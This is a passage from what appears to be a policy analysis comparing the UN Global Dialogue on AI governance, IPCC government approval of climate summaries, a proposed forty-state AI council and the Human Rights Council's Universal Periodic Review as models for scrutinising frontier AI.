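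Some participants had asked for more. Secretary-General Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired one of the discussions, recalled in a United Nations transcript that he had also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of these prohibitions is among the four points, which is unsurprising because a ban that several governments oppose is not an area of convergence.

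The meeting also produced many voluntary promises, with more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives displayed on an online hub connected to the dialogue. Tammsaar passed on a challenge to participants to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to the next meeting; outsiders would at least be able to check commitments that were named.

At a Brookings event on 23 July, several experts called the meeting a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others thought the meeting's discussion had stayed abstract. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) considered the dialogue a rare opportunity while other routes to international cooperation are rapidly narrowing.

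### Is there any point in talking to everyone?

The best argument for universal talks is that most governments have no other forum. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, were in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Frontier AI will affect people in those countries whether or not their governments have any influence over it. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in 2025, Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, called their full inclusion "key", according to the UN press service. "We are here not to be a footnote," said a delegate from a small country, whom López quoted when closing the Geneva meeting.

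Universal membership also makes criticism harder to dismiss. A company or government can reject a report from a small group of rich countries as the work of competitors, but this would be harder if most countries had heard the evidence and accepted it.

However, most governments came to Geneva more interested in building their own AI capacity than in examining frontier developers. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This priority is reasonable for a country with few AI specialists and little computing power, but it means that a forum open to every state will spend much of its time on access to AI. A government that hopes for cheap access to an American or Chinese company's models may also be reluctant to question that company in public.

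The critics are therefore right that the dialogue cannot currently scrutinise anyone. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum to which no actor owes an explanation. It could still be useful as a place to hear the findings of scrutiny done elsewhere. Some of the experts at the Brookings event thought the panel's report had already extended the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. A regulator or large public buyer that hears in New York that a developer's safeguards failed can act at home, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

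### The November 2026 vote

Fifteen months after adopting the founding resolution by consensus, governments split over a Russian draft ostensibly meant to support the panel and the dialogue. Russia submitted it to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions and includes all 193 members. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China were among those voting for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

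The 13-paragraph draft affirmed the UN's central role in global discussion of AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the use of AI systems. It also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and asked for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these provisions would allow either body to question a company.

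The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian outlets report 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution from the same meeting, so someone may have copied the figure from one vote to the other. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count.

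That leaves 136 votes, and the 79 in favour were 58% of them. A simple majority required only 69, so the draft passed comfortably. A two-thirds majority would have required 91. If all 57 opponents had held firm, Russia would have needed 114 votes in favour to reach two-thirds, and so the support of another 35 states. The 79 supporters made up only 41% of the UN's membership.

Opponents gave several reasons:

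- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before any substantive discussion. This was probably a reference to the coming review of the Global Digital Compact.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections.
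- Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy ambassador said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by "a handful of states and corporations". Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in making AI and in setting the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

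Many governments that want UN talks on AI evidently did not want Russia to write the terms, so the 57 votes do not amount to opposition to the dialogue itself. The European Union had welcomed both bodies in 2025, and only two states voted against the panel's members in February 2026. China supported the draft and the United States opposed it, which shows the limits of a majority, since the Assembly can outvote the American government without making American companies any more willing to talk.

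The draft goes to the full Assembly in December 2026. The same 193 states vote there, so a similar result is likely unless Russia changes the text.

### New York and the 2027 review

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page names the co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their job is harder than the first pair's because the Assembly has told them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

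A July 2025 draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) provided for a more formal process, with "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on those understandings. The declaration would not have been legally binding, but critics could have quoted it against governments that ignored it. The final resolution replaced negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration.

The Assembly did not specify how many governments have to agree on the understandings. If all of them must, the United States or Russia could block any sentence about examining frontier developers. If the co-chairs settle for a majority, governments could split as they did in November. Companies and civil society groups can send contributions, but the consultations are between governments. Guterres, who has championed both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026. Some experts at the Brookings event thought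 the changes in UN leadership made the way forward unclear.

Whatever the governments agree on will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly "may" then decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue on their present terms. Participants at the Brookings event understood the dialogue to have a mandate for only one more meeting, while the panel has three years. The resolution is less clear, because it makes the dialogue annual but names host events only for 2026 and 2027. A government that wants to end the dialogue after the New York meeting would therefore have an argument, though not a conclusive one.

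Supporters could use the review to propose further measures, such as inviting developers to reply in writing to the panel's findings. A simple majority should be enough for that. Securing money is harder because budget decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a split like November's would fall well short. The dialogue, like the panel, relies on existing UN resources and donations. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the New York meeting.

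## Governments approving science: the climate panel and a proposed AI council

Governments can question the AI panel's co-chairs, but they have no say over its findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, governments approve every line of the summaries that ministers and journalists read. In April 2025 three scholars working with Oxford University proposed a looser version of this arrangement for AI, in which a council of states would vote on the experts' annual report. The IPCC's record is good evidence of what governments do to findings when they have power over them.

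### How a climate report is made

Every member of the UN or of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, belongs to the IPCC. Government delegates meet in a plenary, which decides whether to commission a report and agrees its outline, schedule and budget. An elected bureau chooses the authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the bureau can add experts known for their publications, under procedures that the IPCC has amended several times (IPCC, 2013).

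IPCC authors assess existing research, as the AI panel does. Outside experts comment on a first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft for at least eight more weeks, and governments comment again on the summary before they meet to approve it. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, the IPCC's assessment reports involve 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

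The IPCC requires its authors to identify competing views that have significant scientific support and to give the arguments for each. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The AI panel has left both matters open. Tucker and colleagues asked it for something similar, and the panel could adopt both practices without giving governments any power over its text.

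Governments *approve* a summary line by line but only *accept* the full report as a whole, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). A summary has about 30 pages, and the full report has more than 1,000. The report carries a notice that governments have not approved it in detail. After acceptance, authors can change its substance only to make it consistent with the summary, so governments' edits to the summary can still indirectly change the chapters.

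Governments approve summaries by consensus, but the written rule does not give each of them an absolute veto. The IPCC's principles require "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If the plenary judges it impossible, governments explain their differing views on the report and can have them recorded. The threat of recording a dissent can help secure agreement. Hughes (2024) recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection at a 1995 session in Madrid when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

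### Inside an approval session

An approval session usually takes about five days and often runs through the last night. The draft appears on a screen and the chair takes comments on one passage at a time. Its authors explain the evidence and judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying chapter. When delegates cannot agree, some of them work on the wording with the authors in a smaller group. The authors can resist a change that misrepresents the chapter, but they are in a weaker position to resist a deletion, because leaving out a true statement does not contradict the chapter.

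Every member government can take part, but few do so fully. Hughes counted an average of 111 governments at the sessions that approved the IPCC's synthesis reports. Most countries sent a single delegate, who could not follow several small groups at once. When governments approved the three main summaries of the sixth assessment in 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

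The authors are also unrepresentative. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of those who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. Hughes therefore sees approval as the stage at which developing countries can contest an account of climate change written mostly by scientists from richer ones. This is a serious argument for government approval, which frustrated authors tend to overlook.

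### The figures that governments removed in 2014

The most famous dispute over approval took place in Berlin in April 2014. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), delegates from 107 countries met there to approve the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation, which means reducing emissions. Figures in the draft showed greenhouse gas emissions by region and by income group.

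Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries had taken the lead in cutting emissions. Governments were by then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the division between developed and developing countries was perhaps the most contentious issue. Sorting countries by income would have drawn attention to fast-growing economies that had no Kyoto targets. Several of these countries objected that negotiators would use the figures against them.

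A small group worked on the problem for three days and failed, so the figures and related text were removed. Hughes counts four deleted figures. A team led by Katharine Mach, which later measured the changes to the IPCC's summaries, counted three, plus ten panels within figures. Governments also cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233.

Robert Stavins, a coordinating lead author, asked in a blog post a few days later whether the approval process was broken. He was surprised at how freely governments insisted on detailed changes for political reasons, Carbon Brief reported. Other authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, with commentaries that disagreed about what had gone wrong:

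- David Victor, writing with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, saw little hope of reform. Bodies that need consensus handle politically difficult topics very badly, he told National Geographic (2014), and he saw no way to fix this. The article suggested relying more on national assessments for controversial subjects.
- Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought that complaints of government overreach were too simple. Shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy, they argued, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Political implications of data presentation*. They wanted to keep approval because it gives governments a share in the result.
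- Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, did not think procedure was the main problem. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he blamed the way facts and values become entangled.

Edenhofer's diagnosis fits this case best. Even if all the emissions figures were correct, the choice of groups would still suggest who ought to cut more. But the governments removed the comparison, which left readers of the summary less informed, when they could have replaced the income groups with a fairer classification or printed two classifications side by side.

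### What happened to eight summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft sent to governments with the final text for all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

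They also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The earlier changes were more often about clarity and scientific rigour. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes behind changes made in the session and 6% of those behind the earlier changes.

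These results suggest that most editing is harmless or helpful. However, one of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary. The researchers used their inside knowledge to judge why people had made each change, and an outsider might have viewed some of the edits less favourably.

The count of deletions depends less on judgement. Mach and colleagues divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the eight summaries. It was 0.33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, and accounts of both sessions describe unusually severe political tension.

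The approval process more often lengthened sensitive findings than removed them. In 2013, for example, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the finding that warming depends on cumulative emissions, which implies a limited global "carbon budget". It was the last part of the 2013 summary to win approval, according to *Changing climate change*. The summary's drafters had heard of the objections in advance and prepared for them, and the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

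The result can also depend on the session. Governments approved a box about the climate convention's basic objective in the 2014 impacts summary and lengthened it by a third, but later that year they deleted a box on the same subject from the synthesis summary. Mach and colleagues think the chair's handling of a meeting matters a good deal.

Word counts do not measure vagueness. By Hughes's account, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times during the 2022 approval of the mitigation summary to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word makes a sentence longer but limits it to uncaptured emissions. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during the approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

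Kari De Pryck's *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021) uses ethnographic methods to study how participants agreed on the 2014 synthesis summary. About 450 people attended the session in Copenhagen, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). De Pryck describes a consensus between governments and authors on the document as a whole, not on its individual statements. Each side made compromises at different stages in return for seeing its own perspective somewhere in the text. A single sentence quoted from the summary may therefore not express what every government believes.

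### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also delay a report before anyone has written it. Since 2024 they have failed to agree on when to publish the three main parts of the seventh assessment. The October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the dates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

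Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three parts by 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted that schedule, saying that authors and reviewers, particularly in developing countries, need more time. On 4 December 2026 the governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget, which the dispute had delayed, but again postponed a decision on the timetable. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), the next meeting is expected in Singapore in March 2027.

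A majority supported the faster schedule at a meeting in Lima in 2025, but could not adopt it because decisions require consensus. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) quotes an observer from the Quaker UN Office who thought that the blocking governments had some genuine concerns, but were also using arguments about capacity to hide reasons they would not give in public. The second claim is plausible, because many of the poorest countries, which have the least capacity, wanted the reports sooner.

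Under the IPCC's principles, if the plenary judges consensus impossible on a procedural question, WMO's general regulations apply, which would presumably mean a vote. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out in Lima that the timetable is normally a procedural matter. The majority has still sought consensus, perhaps because it will need its opponents to approve the summaries later.

### Does approval bind governments or let them edit?

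Defenders of approval say that a government cannot easily reject findings it has agreed to line by line. The IPCC similarly says that government endorsement underpins a report's authority. Delegates also have to read the material closely and hear the authors explain it, which may be useful even when the text hardly changes.

Approval binds governments only loosely, though. In 2018 the IPCC approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. In negotiations at that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, although all four belonged to the body that had approved it.

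Critics say that approval lets governments edit the evidence about themselves. The studies support this for a narrow but important class of findings, those that sort countries into groups or bear directly on what each should do. Governments are much more likely to remove these than global statements about physics or economic damage, which usually stay in, often with more explanation.

A body set up to scrutinise frontier AI would produce a lot of that second kind of text. A finding about emissions can be spread across every country, but frontier AI comes mostly from a few companies in the United States and China, so almost any specific criticism would have an obvious target. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that AI's effects are also harder to measure than climate change and more closely tied to national strategic interests, so objectors could more easily say that the evidence is too thin.

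### A council of forty states

The Oxford proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), aimed to give governments a stake in an AI report without letting any one of them block it. It responded to the zero draft of the AI panel's founding resolution, which had an advisory committee of forty people serving in a personal capacity. Morse and colleagues wanted a committee of forty states instead, based partly on the councils that run the UN's nuclear and aviation agencies.

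The General Assembly would elect the council's member states for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four guaranteed seats, and the rest would be open. By custom, the leading AI countries would always be included. The council would meet three times a year.

Between 15 and 20 experts would write the annual report. The proposal would bar anyone who currently works for a government or company, or earns significant consulting income from one, but would allow former employees. This is much stricter than the rule for the actual AI panel. Up to three people from industry could join each of the four working groups below the experts, and a separate council of companies would advise the experts.

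The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council supported an amendment. Any state that disagreed with the text could say so in a footnote. The states would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but two-thirds would be enough. Morse and colleagues compared the footnotes to the reservations that states can attach when they join a treaty, and argued that a report due every year cannot wait for unanimity.

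### What two-thirds means in practice

Amending or approving a report takes a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes if all forty states vote. Those 27 states can rewrite any finding, even if the experts object. Any 14 states can block an amendment or the whole report, because at most 26 would be left to support it.

Morse and colleagues did not specify whether two-thirds refers to all the council's members or only to those voting. This makes a large difference when states abstain:

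| Situation | Votes needed to amend or approve | No votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 vote | 27 | 14 |
| 10 abstain, two-thirds of those voting | 20 | 11 |
| 10 abstain, two-thirds of all members | 27 | 4 |

Under the last rule, four opponents could stop a report if ten others abstained. Many governments that want good relations with both the United States and China would probably abstain on a contested finding about either country, so a founding text would need to define how abstentions count.

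States could also use their power to block a report to change what it says. Suppose 14 states want to remove a finding that developers' safety tests are inadequate. They need 27 votes, 13 more than they have, but they can threaten to reject the whole report unless the finding is removed. If 13 of the other 26 states would rather lose a paragraph than the whole report, the finding will be removed. The experts might also soften it beforehand to avoid the confrontation.

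The November 2026 vote on Russia's AI draft, which split 58% to 42%, gives a rough idea of how divided a council could be. A council of forty that divided in the same proportion would split 23 to 17. Under a two-thirds rule, neither side could amend the text alone, and either could block the report. States might well divide differently over a scientific document, but a two-thirds rule works smoothly only when most governments broadly agree.

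Under the proposal, fourteen states could deny the annual report official standing, but they could not keep most of the evidence from the public. Working groups would publish their twice-yearly reports, and shorter ones on urgent topics, as preliminary drafts without a council vote.

### Ownership against independence

The Oxford council would be harder to obstruct than the climate panel. A single government can hold up an IPCC summary until the others give in or agree to record its dissent, but on the council it would need 13 allies. The United States and China would have one vote each and no veto. However, a coalition of 27 states could insert its own wording over the experts' objections, because the proposal lacks the IPCC's rule that a summary must be consistent with the chapters. The council's founders could fix this by letting the experts reject any amendment that the evidence doesn't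 support.

The AI panel that the Assembly actually created faces neither danger, because no government votes on its text. It can also move faster, as it did with its brief on the OpenAI incident. The IPCC's rules for a technical paper, one of its shorter products, require at least four weeks for expert and government comments and another four for a final government review. The paper can use only material from earlier IPCC reports. The Oxford plan would also have allowed a quick response, through a working group's draft.

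In exchange, governments have less stake in the AI panel's findings. A minister who dislikes a report can truthfully say that no government agreed to it. A vote probably would not have solved this where it matters most, since the United States objected to the panel before it had written anything, and four governments distanced themselves from the 1.5°C report even after approving its summary.

Governments could have a visible part in the AI panel's reports with far fewer drawbacks than approval. The Assembly could use the 2027 review to let any state attach a signed dissent, with reasons, to a finding, but not change the finding itself. The 1995 episode in Madrid suggests that some governments would rather drop a weak objection than sign it.

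## Public review of every state: the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council in Geneva has only 47 members, but its Universal Periodic Review covers all 193 UN member states. Each government answers questions from the others about its human rights record. Governments criticise one another by name, and the government under review cannot strike out a criticism it dislikes, whereas governments on the climate panel negotiate the wording of findings about themselves. The Universal Periodic Review is probably the closest thing the UN has to a working model for reviewing how governments supervise AI companies. It is also in trouble, because the United States has now twice refused to attend its own review.

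### Winning and losing a seat

The General Assembly created the Council in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, had complained a year earlier that states sought seats on the Commission to protect themselves from criticism or to criticise others. Terman and Voeten (2017) quote the complaint in *The relational politics of shame*, a statistical study of the periodic review.

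*Human Rights Council* (2006), the UN General Assembly's founding resolution, gave 13 seats each to Africa and Asia, eight to Latin America and the Caribbean, seven to Western Europe and "others", and six to Eastern Europe. African and Asian states together hold a majority, with 26 of the 47 seats. Members serve for three years and must take a break after two terms in a row.

A candidate needs 97 votes, a majority of all Assembly members. Governments are supposed to consider a candidate's human rights record, but the Assembly set no minimum standard. The ballot is secret, so no government has to defend its choice.

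The Assembly can suspend a Council member for "gross and systematic violations" by two-thirds of those present and voting, so suspending a state can take fewer votes than electing it. If 80 states voted to suspend, 40 voted against and the other 73 abstained or stayed away, the member would be suspended with 17 fewer votes than it had needed to be elected. The Assembly suspended Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A suspended state still undergoes the periodic review, which covers both members and non-members.

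Electing members has not kept politics out of the Council. Terman and Voeten write that leaked documents showed Britain trading votes with Saudi Arabia so that both would win seats. They also cite Hug, who found voting in the Council as politicised as it had been in the Commission.

Politicised votes can still be informative, though. In earlier work on the Commission, Lebovic and Voeten argued that a condemnation showed that a state had a poor record and too few allies to block the vote. International lenders could use that as a signal. Bovens allowed for this kind of consequence, which somebody other than the forum imposes.

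### How a review works

The Council settled the procedure in 2007, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2007) contains the full text. Reviewers judge a state against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties it has joined and any voluntary pledges. They also take account of the laws of war where these apply.

Before the review, the state may submit a report of up to 20 pages about itself. The UN human rights office compiles up to ten pages from other UN sources, such as expert committees, and summarises information from campaign groups and other outsiders in up to ten more. All three documents should be ready six weeks before the session. A government that leaves an embarrassing subject out of its own report cannot keep it out of the other two.

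Next, the Council draws lots to pick three of its members, from different regions, as rapporteurs, known as the troika. The state under review may ask for one of them to come from its own region and may ask once for a replacement. A chosen rapporteur may also withdraw, in which case the state under review draws another by lot from the same region, according to the United Nations' *Modalities for the Selection of Troikas*. The troika can pass on written questions in advance and is responsible for the report. It has no special role in the questioning, which limits how much a friendly troika can protect the state.

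The session lasts three and a half hours. The state has 70 minutes to present its record and reply, and the other governments share 140 minutes, according to *States under review*, a guide by UPR Info, a Geneva non-profit that tracks the reviews. Any UN member can speak, whether or not it sits on the Council. If 100 of them do, each gets 84 seconds, enough to read out a recommendation or two but not to follow up an evasive answer. Campaign groups may attend but cannot question the government at this stage.

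Afterwards the troika drafts a report with UN staff and the state that summarises the discussion and lists every recommendation. The state either supports or merely "notes" each recommendation, and since 2011 it has been expected to do so in writing. The Council then discusses the outcome for up to an hour before adopting it. The country's independent human rights institution, if accredited, can speak directly after the government, and campaign groups can comment too.

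This procedure avoids the problem that held up the IPCC's summaries, because governments do not have to agree on the recommendations. Each recommendation is attributed to the government that made it, and the state under review can reject it but cannot remove it from the report. The drawback is that nobody reconciles the recommendations or decides which matter most, so the Council publishes a long list of individual governments' views without an overall judgement of its own.

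Each state is reviewed again about four and a half years later. The revised rules in the UN General Assembly's *Review of the Human Rights Council* (2011) direct later reviews to focus on what has happened to accepted recommendations and on new developments. They also encourage states to send a voluntary update halfway through. A government that wants an easy second review therefore has some reason to accept only recommendations it expects to carry out anyway.

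### Friends, rivals and the harshness of criticism

Tunisia's first review, in 2008, subjected the government to little scrutiny. More than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, an aid donor, called the country a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and also a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. A popular uprising drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011.

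Terman and Voeten tested how typical this was, using 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. These covered 192 countries in the first round and 112 in the second. Researchers at UPR Info had classified each recommendation by what it asked for, and Terman and Voeten grouped the classes into three levels of severity. States readily accepted mild requests and were much more reluctant to accept demanding ones:

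| Severity | What the recommendation asks for | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no change, such as sharing good practice | 96% |
| 2 | General steps, such as engaging with an issue | 84% |
| 3 | A change in behaviour | 56% |

Governments commented in about a quarter of the 58,224 possible pairings of reviewer and reviewed state. The study measured political closeness by how similarly two countries voted in the General Assembly. A reviewer one standard deviation closer to the state under review made recommendations 0.13 points milder on the three-point severity scale. Recommendations from military allies of the state under review and from countries that bought its weapons were also slightly milder. These differences are real but small, and military allies still made 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity.

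Terman and Voeten then examined which recommendations states accepted. They compared recommendations on similar issues and of similar severity, and allowed for fixed differences between countries and years. A one-standard-deviation increase in political closeness raised the probability of acceptance by six percentage points, and by eight points for the most demanding recommendations. A recommendation from a state's arms supplier was about five points more likely to be accepted. The results for aid donors were inconsistent.

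They argue that a government expects its rivals to attack it and can dismiss their criticism as hostility. A friendly government gives something up by criticising, so its criticism is a more credible warning that the relationship could suffer. On this view, politics gives the review its force, and trying to remove it would be a mistake.

Some of the six points may instead reflect friendly governments asking for what they know the state under review will accept. States under review have an incentive to recruit friendly speakers, as Terman and Voeten note, and a friendly government could clear its recommendation with them beforehand. Two recommendations with the same severity code can also differ considerably in wording. The study cannot separate the two explanations. It measures only what governments say they accept and has no data on how they treat people afterwards.

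Terman and Voeten found no evidence that governments were softer on others in the year of their own review, as they should have been if the common complaint about trading leniency were right. Reviewers with better records on physical abuses such as torture were also more successful at getting their recommendations accepted, so credibility seems to matter as well as friendship.

Terman has since become more pessimistic about public criticism in general. In a later book, summarised in the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, Terman argues that governments shame each other most where it is least likely to work, and that this can make abuses worse. That fits the earlier study fairly well, since rivals are the most willing to criticise each other but their criticism is also the easiest to ignore.

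### What happens to accepted recommendations

UPR Info found in 2014 that, two and a half years after their reviews, states had fully or partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted and 19% of those they had not accepted (quoted in Terman and Voeten).

The 29-point gap does not show that accepting a recommendation makes a government act on it, because states accept easy recommendations more often than hard ones and can accept measures already going through parliament. The count also combines full and partial action, so a government that set up a committee might be counted with one that abolished the death penalty. The 19% is more surprising, because it suggests that governments sometimes act on recommendations they publicly declined to accept.

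Governments' accounts of their own progress can establish that a law exists or that an agency has a budget, and outsiders can check these facts. They are much weaker evidence that police behave differently, and they can't show what the government would have done without the review. Governments with good news are also more likely to send a voluntary update, so the updates as a whole probably make the process look more effective than it is.

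Reporting is still useful when governments are dishonest, because once a government has claimed in Geneva that it carried out a recommendation, a journalist or opposition politician at home can ask for proof.

### Diplomats compared with expert committees

The UN also reviews human rights through ten treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts that monitor how states carry out particular treaties. The treaty bodies and the periodic review work in parallel with little coordination, according to Leiden University's *When recommendations collide*.

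Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, used interviews and a survey to compare the two systems on whether people think each one puts pressure on states, helps them learn and gives an accurate picture of their performance, and whether people think this leads states to comply. Earlier, Carraro, Conzelmann and Vanhoonacker-Kormoss (2017), in *A double-edged sword*, studied the same systems and reported that the periodic review succeeds in putting pressure on states but that people often consider it unfair to certain groups of states.

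Perceptions are reasonable to measure here, because embarrassment can influence officials only if they feel it. But they are poor evidence of whether human rights improved, and people who work with a UN process every day have reasons to think well of it.

Terman and Voeten observe that the periodic review also rarely uncovers new abuses, because everything passes through government delegations. In their view, the UN's independent human rights experts seldom uncover new abuses either. A peer review is best thought of as a way to make a government respond to what others have already uncovered.

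Running both kinds of review at once may produce contradictions. *The more the better?* (Carraro, 2022), a study of UN work against torture, found few contradictions, but those that occurred let states choose the recommendations they preferred. The Leiden article adds that governments hostile to scrutiny can cite such conflicts as proof that UN recommendations are biased or optional.

### When a government refuses to appear

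Israel was the first state to miss its review, in early 2013. According to TRT World, the Council adopted without a vote a decision on non-cooperation and set a new date, and Israel attended later that year. Postponing the review became the precedent for handling a state's absence.

It has been harder to persuade the United States to return. It left the Council in 2025, accusing it of bias against America and Israel, and announced in August that it would boycott its own review. No American delegation came to the review on 7 November 2025. The government had not sent a report about itself either, although Raja (2025), writing for the Third World Network, noted that the other two documents for the review were available online. Hundreds of campaign groups had contributed evidence, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025).

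The Council followed the 2013 precedent. It called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked the Council's president to keep trying to secure it, and moved the review to November 2026. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, China's representative complained that the text was too weak because it did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report. Cuba's representative accused the US government of fearing the result. The European Union, in milder terms, regretted the US absence. None of them asked for a vote.

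The United States again did not attend its review on 10 November 2026, arguing that taking part would imply support for the Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). The Council postponed the review for a second time, again by consensus, and Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* gives the new window as 18 to 29 January 2027. The Council holds that a review cannot go ahead without the country concerned, as the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026) explains. Any government willing to accept the embarrassment can therefore stop its own review by not attending.

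A state can also stop cooperating partway through its review. Nicaragua presented its report and heard recommendations, then stayed away when the Council was due to adopt the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups.

Under the rules, the Council is to "address, as appropriate, cases of persistent non-cooperation" after "exhausting all efforts" to encourage a state to cooperate. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) points out that this is the only provision on the subject. The rules do not define "persistent" or list any penalties.

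Campaigners and specialists have suggested several responses:

- Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) wants the Council to ask the UN human rights chief for a briefing on the United States in March 2027, with victims and campaign groups taking part.
- UPR Info would bar a state that has not completed its own review from taking part in other states' reviews. This is fair, but it would hardly trouble a government that has rejected the whole process.
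- The Council could review the state in its absence. UPR Info opposes this, because the process is meant to be a dialogue and would turn into a one-sided exercise.

The Council has the legal power to discuss the United States. Outside the periodic review, it can address human rights violations in any country, and a member can call a special session with the backing of a third of the Council, or 16 states. The Council follows the rules of the Assembly's committees, so a simple majority of those voting would normally be enough to adopt a text. But its members have lacked the will to use these powers against a state that many of them depend on for trade or defence. Patience is also defensible, since it worked with Israel and a harsher response could end any chance of an American return.

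Members will soon have a chance to tighten the rules. The Council must decide by its March 2027 session when the next round of reviews will start, and two facilitators are consulting governments on how to run it. Adopting any reform by consensus will require the agreement of states that may one day want to skip their own reviews.

### Could governments review each other's AI oversight?

Much of the procedure would work for AI. A government could report on how it supervises AI developers, including what officials did after a serious incident. UN staff could add relevant findings from the AI panel. Independent evaluators, researchers and company employees could supply the third document, which would matter most where a government knows little about its own companies or prefers not to disclose what it knows. Other governments would make recommendations, and the government under review would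 have to accept or decline each one publicly.

Keeping each recommendation under its sponsor's name would be especially useful. The United States or China could then reject a proposal for compulsory outside testing but not delete it, and no coalition could negotiate its removal, whereas 27 states could do so on the Oxford council.

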